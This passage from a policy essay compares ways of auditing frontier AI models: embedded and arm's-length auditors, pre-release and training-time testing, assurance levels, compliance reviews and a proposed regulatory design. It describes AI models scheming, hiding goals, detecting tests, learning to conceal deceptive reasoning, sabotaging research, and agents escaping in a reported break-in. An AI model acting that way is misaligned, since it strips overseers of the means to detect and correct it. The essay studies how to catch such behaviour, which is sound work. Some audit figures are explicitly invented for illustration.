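| Embedded audit with protected publication | 72% | 50 | about 69 |
| Embedded audit with protected publication plus arm's-length audit before release | 83% | 70 | about 85 |

On these numbers, giving the embedded auditor a firm right to publish helps more than adding a second auditor, and takes 20 fewer person-weeks. Assuming that the two auditors' failures are independent makes the pair look better. If their failures had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both used the same AI model to read records, the pair would report the flaw only 49 percent of the time.

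Several things could reverse the ranking:

- **The publication right might be weak in practice.** The table assumes that a protected auditor reports 90 percent of what it finds. Below about 75 percent, the pair reports more flaws.
- **The arm's-length auditor might be better than assumed.** It would have to find about 59 percent of flaws instead of 40, which might be realistic for jailbreaks but not for problems hidden in training records.
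- **Flaws might appear late.** If more than about 24 percent of them arose after the embedded team had finished, the pair would do better, because the second auditor would see the version that customers get.
- **The second audit might make the first more honest.** An embedded auditor who expects an outsider to find the same flaw has less to gain by keeping quiet. The pair pulls ahead if this raises the share of findings that the weakly protected auditor reports from 45 percent to about 69.

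The power to delay a release could matter more than any of these, because it makes developers more likely to fix a reported flaw. But a government could attach that power to either kind of audit, so it is not a reason to prefer the pair.

A second team could also check the first team's working papers instead of starting again. In a hundred weakly protected embedded audits, the auditors find 80 flaws and report 36. If the second team got half of the other 44 published, the total would rise to 58, almost as many as with a separate audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which another auditor with the same access repeats the work.

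### Harm before release, and Apollo's case

An audit before release cannot prevent theft, misuse or other harm that happens before the audit. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warned that a model could also sabotage research during internal use. METR called testing before release "likely a necessary measure" but not a sufficient one, and wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

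The Hugging Face break-in supported this argument, since OpenAI's main model in that attack was an internal research model. It also showed how hard it is to know in advance what to test for. Cotra (2026) wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that before investigating, she had imagined a few agents escaping separately, or one agent creating several others. She had not expected anything on the scale she found.

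Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident happened much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and that a finished model may detect that it is being tested.

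In its essay on training-run assessments, Apollo explains why a final model may be harder to judge than an unfinished one. It says a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other situations. Partway through training, a model may still scheme clumsily or have reasoning that is easy to understand, but by the end it may have learned to hide its goal.

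Suppose the developer's staff notice a model reasoning about how to deceive them and add training examples with more acceptable reasoning. The model might stop trying to deceive them, or it might only learn to stop writing about it. If staff repeat this repair many times, reasoning that shows no sign of deception becomes weak evidence that the final model is safe.

Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and rewards, and review a log of what the developer changed and why. The log might be the easiest to share, because it reveals less about the developer's methods than the data does. Apollo admits that it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen scheming emerge outside experiments. Apollo also hopes to do this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But METR's argument about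 internal use does not depend on a theory of scheming, and the break-in supports it.

Defenders of a release stage reasonably reply that it could cover more than tests of the final checkpoint. The rules could require evidence that auditors had gathered months earlier, including results from several checkpoints, the log of changes and records of internal use. For the risk of subversion, it would be reasonable to require evidence on the four claims that Apollo Research is examining at OpenAI. Developers would then have a reason to let auditors in early, because a developer that kept them out during training would have little evidence to submit.

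This reply works for any model the developer wants to sell, but not for one that stays inside the company, and an audit at release comes too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use. Accepting this reply also means accepting much of Apollo's point, because embedded auditors would then find most of the problems, and the release stage would mainly ensure that someone acted on their findings.

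### Four levels of assurance

How long an audit should take depends partly on how confident people need to be in its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These describe the whole audit, including how much the auditor has to trust the company, while the three levels from Charnock and colleagues describe only the auditor's access.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence |
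|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; limited company documents | Can find obvious dangers; relies heavily on the company's statements |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access to key systems; incident records; staff interviews | Can find negligence and selective reporting; could miss problems outside the samples or sophisticated fraud |
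| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Conclusions highly likely to be true; could miss extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Meant to hold up even if the company is actively trying to deceive |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. Either level would cost several million dollars a year, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

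A stage that lasts only a few weeks can therefore reach AAL-1 at best. It could support a conclusion such as "we found no evidence that the model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack", but not the claim that the company has hidden nothing. A government that wanted AAL-2 would have to send in auditors months before the planned release. If a government described an AAL-1 audit as "approved" without stating the level, it would mislead the public.

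### Checking whether a company followed its own rules

Whether a company has followed its own safety framework is one of the questions better suited to a short stage. An outsider checks this in a third-party compliance review, much like the annual audits in Illinois. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. By then, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had committed to compliance reviews.

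Suppose a framework requires a company to test the version of a model it will release for bioweapons skills. A reviewer can compare the test records with the release records to check whether staff tested that version or an earlier checkpoint. This check might take days, and it gives a clear answer whether or not the model recognised the test. If staff tested an earlier checkpoint, the company can rerun the test on the release version.

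*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* also lists security risks, extra costs and damage to the company's reputation as drawbacks, and suggests minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of the review. But even a comprehensive review would pass a company that had weakened its framework just before a release, so it is sensible to include a compliance review in a release stage but not to rely on it in place of the other parts.

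### Whether there are enough auditors

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI takes about 100 person-weeks and covers one risk at one company. If five developers each released three major models a year, and auditors spent 100 person-weeks on each of four risks per model, the work would take 6,000 person-weeks a year, or about 133 full-time auditors working 45 weeks each.

This would use up much of the existing workforce of a few hundred specialists. Finding the right mix of skills would be harder still. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. A surplus of people who can test for jailbreaks would not make up for a lack of people who understand reinforcement learning at this scale.

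Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, and letting a lead auditor hire specialists as subcontractors. They also want limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, since a small nonprofit might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest models for fear of a lawsuit. They warn that demanding more audits than the field can deliver encourages auditors to do less thorough work. A government should therefore start with the few most capable models and expand the requirement as more auditors become available.

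### A combined design

The best use of a release stage is to make developers act on evidence that embedded auditors have already gathered. The time limits below are examples that a government could adjust.

1. **Choosing the auditors.** Before a major training run, an independent fund picks a lead auditor with the right expertise and pays for its staff and computing power. The developer can object to a conflict of interest or a security problem, but not to a critic. The fund publishes the terms, including the risks the audit covers and its assurance level.
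2. **Auditing during training.** The lead auditor's staff work inside the company. They test several checkpoints, inspect samples of the training data and read the log of changes. The developer can ask for redactions only to protect specific secrets, and the regulator always gets the full text.
3. **Checking before wide internal use.** The auditor examines the model's dangerous abilities and the company's security and monitoring before most staff or large groups of agents can use it. If the auditor reports a severe risk, the regulator can restrict internal use until the developer has dealt with it. This step also applies to models that the company never plans to release.
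4. **Testing the release version.** The developer identifies the exact model, safeguards and tools it intends to release. A 20-business-day clock starts only when the auditors have everything they need. The lead auditor compares this version with the earlier evidence and runs a compliance review. For the most dangerous models, a second team that has not worked inside the company tests the safeguards and reads the lead auditor's files.
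5. **Deciding on release.** Both teams send their reports to the regulator and the company's board at the same time. The regulator, not the auditor, decides whether to allow the release, allow it with conditions or delay it. If the regulator misses the deadline, the release goes ahead unless an auditor has reported a severe risk that remains unresolved. A delay lasts up to 20 business days, and renewing it requires written reasons. The developer can appeal to a court or tribunal that rules quickly.
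6. **Monitoring after release.** The developer tells the auditors about planned changes, and automated checks compare the model in use with the one they tested. The approval covers only that version.

Based on the invented figures, the second team seems best reserved for the most dangerous models. Adding it to a protected embedded audit raises the chance of reporting a flaw from 72 to 83 percent, but takes about 188 person-weeks of work for each extra flaw reported. That could be worthwhile for a model that might help someone build a weapon, but not for a slightly cheaper version of an existing one.

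If the regulator has the power to delay a launch, an auditor never has to choose between signing and single-handedly stopping it. Political pressure would remain, and a government could abuse the power to favour one company. The written reasons and quick appeals would make such abuse harder. In the United States, the design would need a new law, since even the FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a model only in an emergency.

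A retest should follow any change that could invalidate an earlier conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute has proposed several triggers, including new tools, fine-tuning for a particular field, and outside advances that bring out new abilities in an old model. Combined with lessons from the recent audits, they suggest this list:

- The developer trains the model further, or the model performs much better on general benchmarks.
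- The developer weakens or replaces an important safeguard.
- The model gets new tools, permissions or software for running many agents together.
- A serious incident occurs, or someone discovers a universal jailbreak.
- The automated checks find that customers are using a different version from the one the auditors tested.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how much a model's abilities must change to require a new audit. The regulator would have to set a provisional threshold and adjust it as auditors learned which changes mattered. Most retests could be narrow. If a developer replaces a filter after a jailbreak, the team that found the jailbreak should attack the new filter before the developer deploys it, but nobody needs to inspect the training data again.
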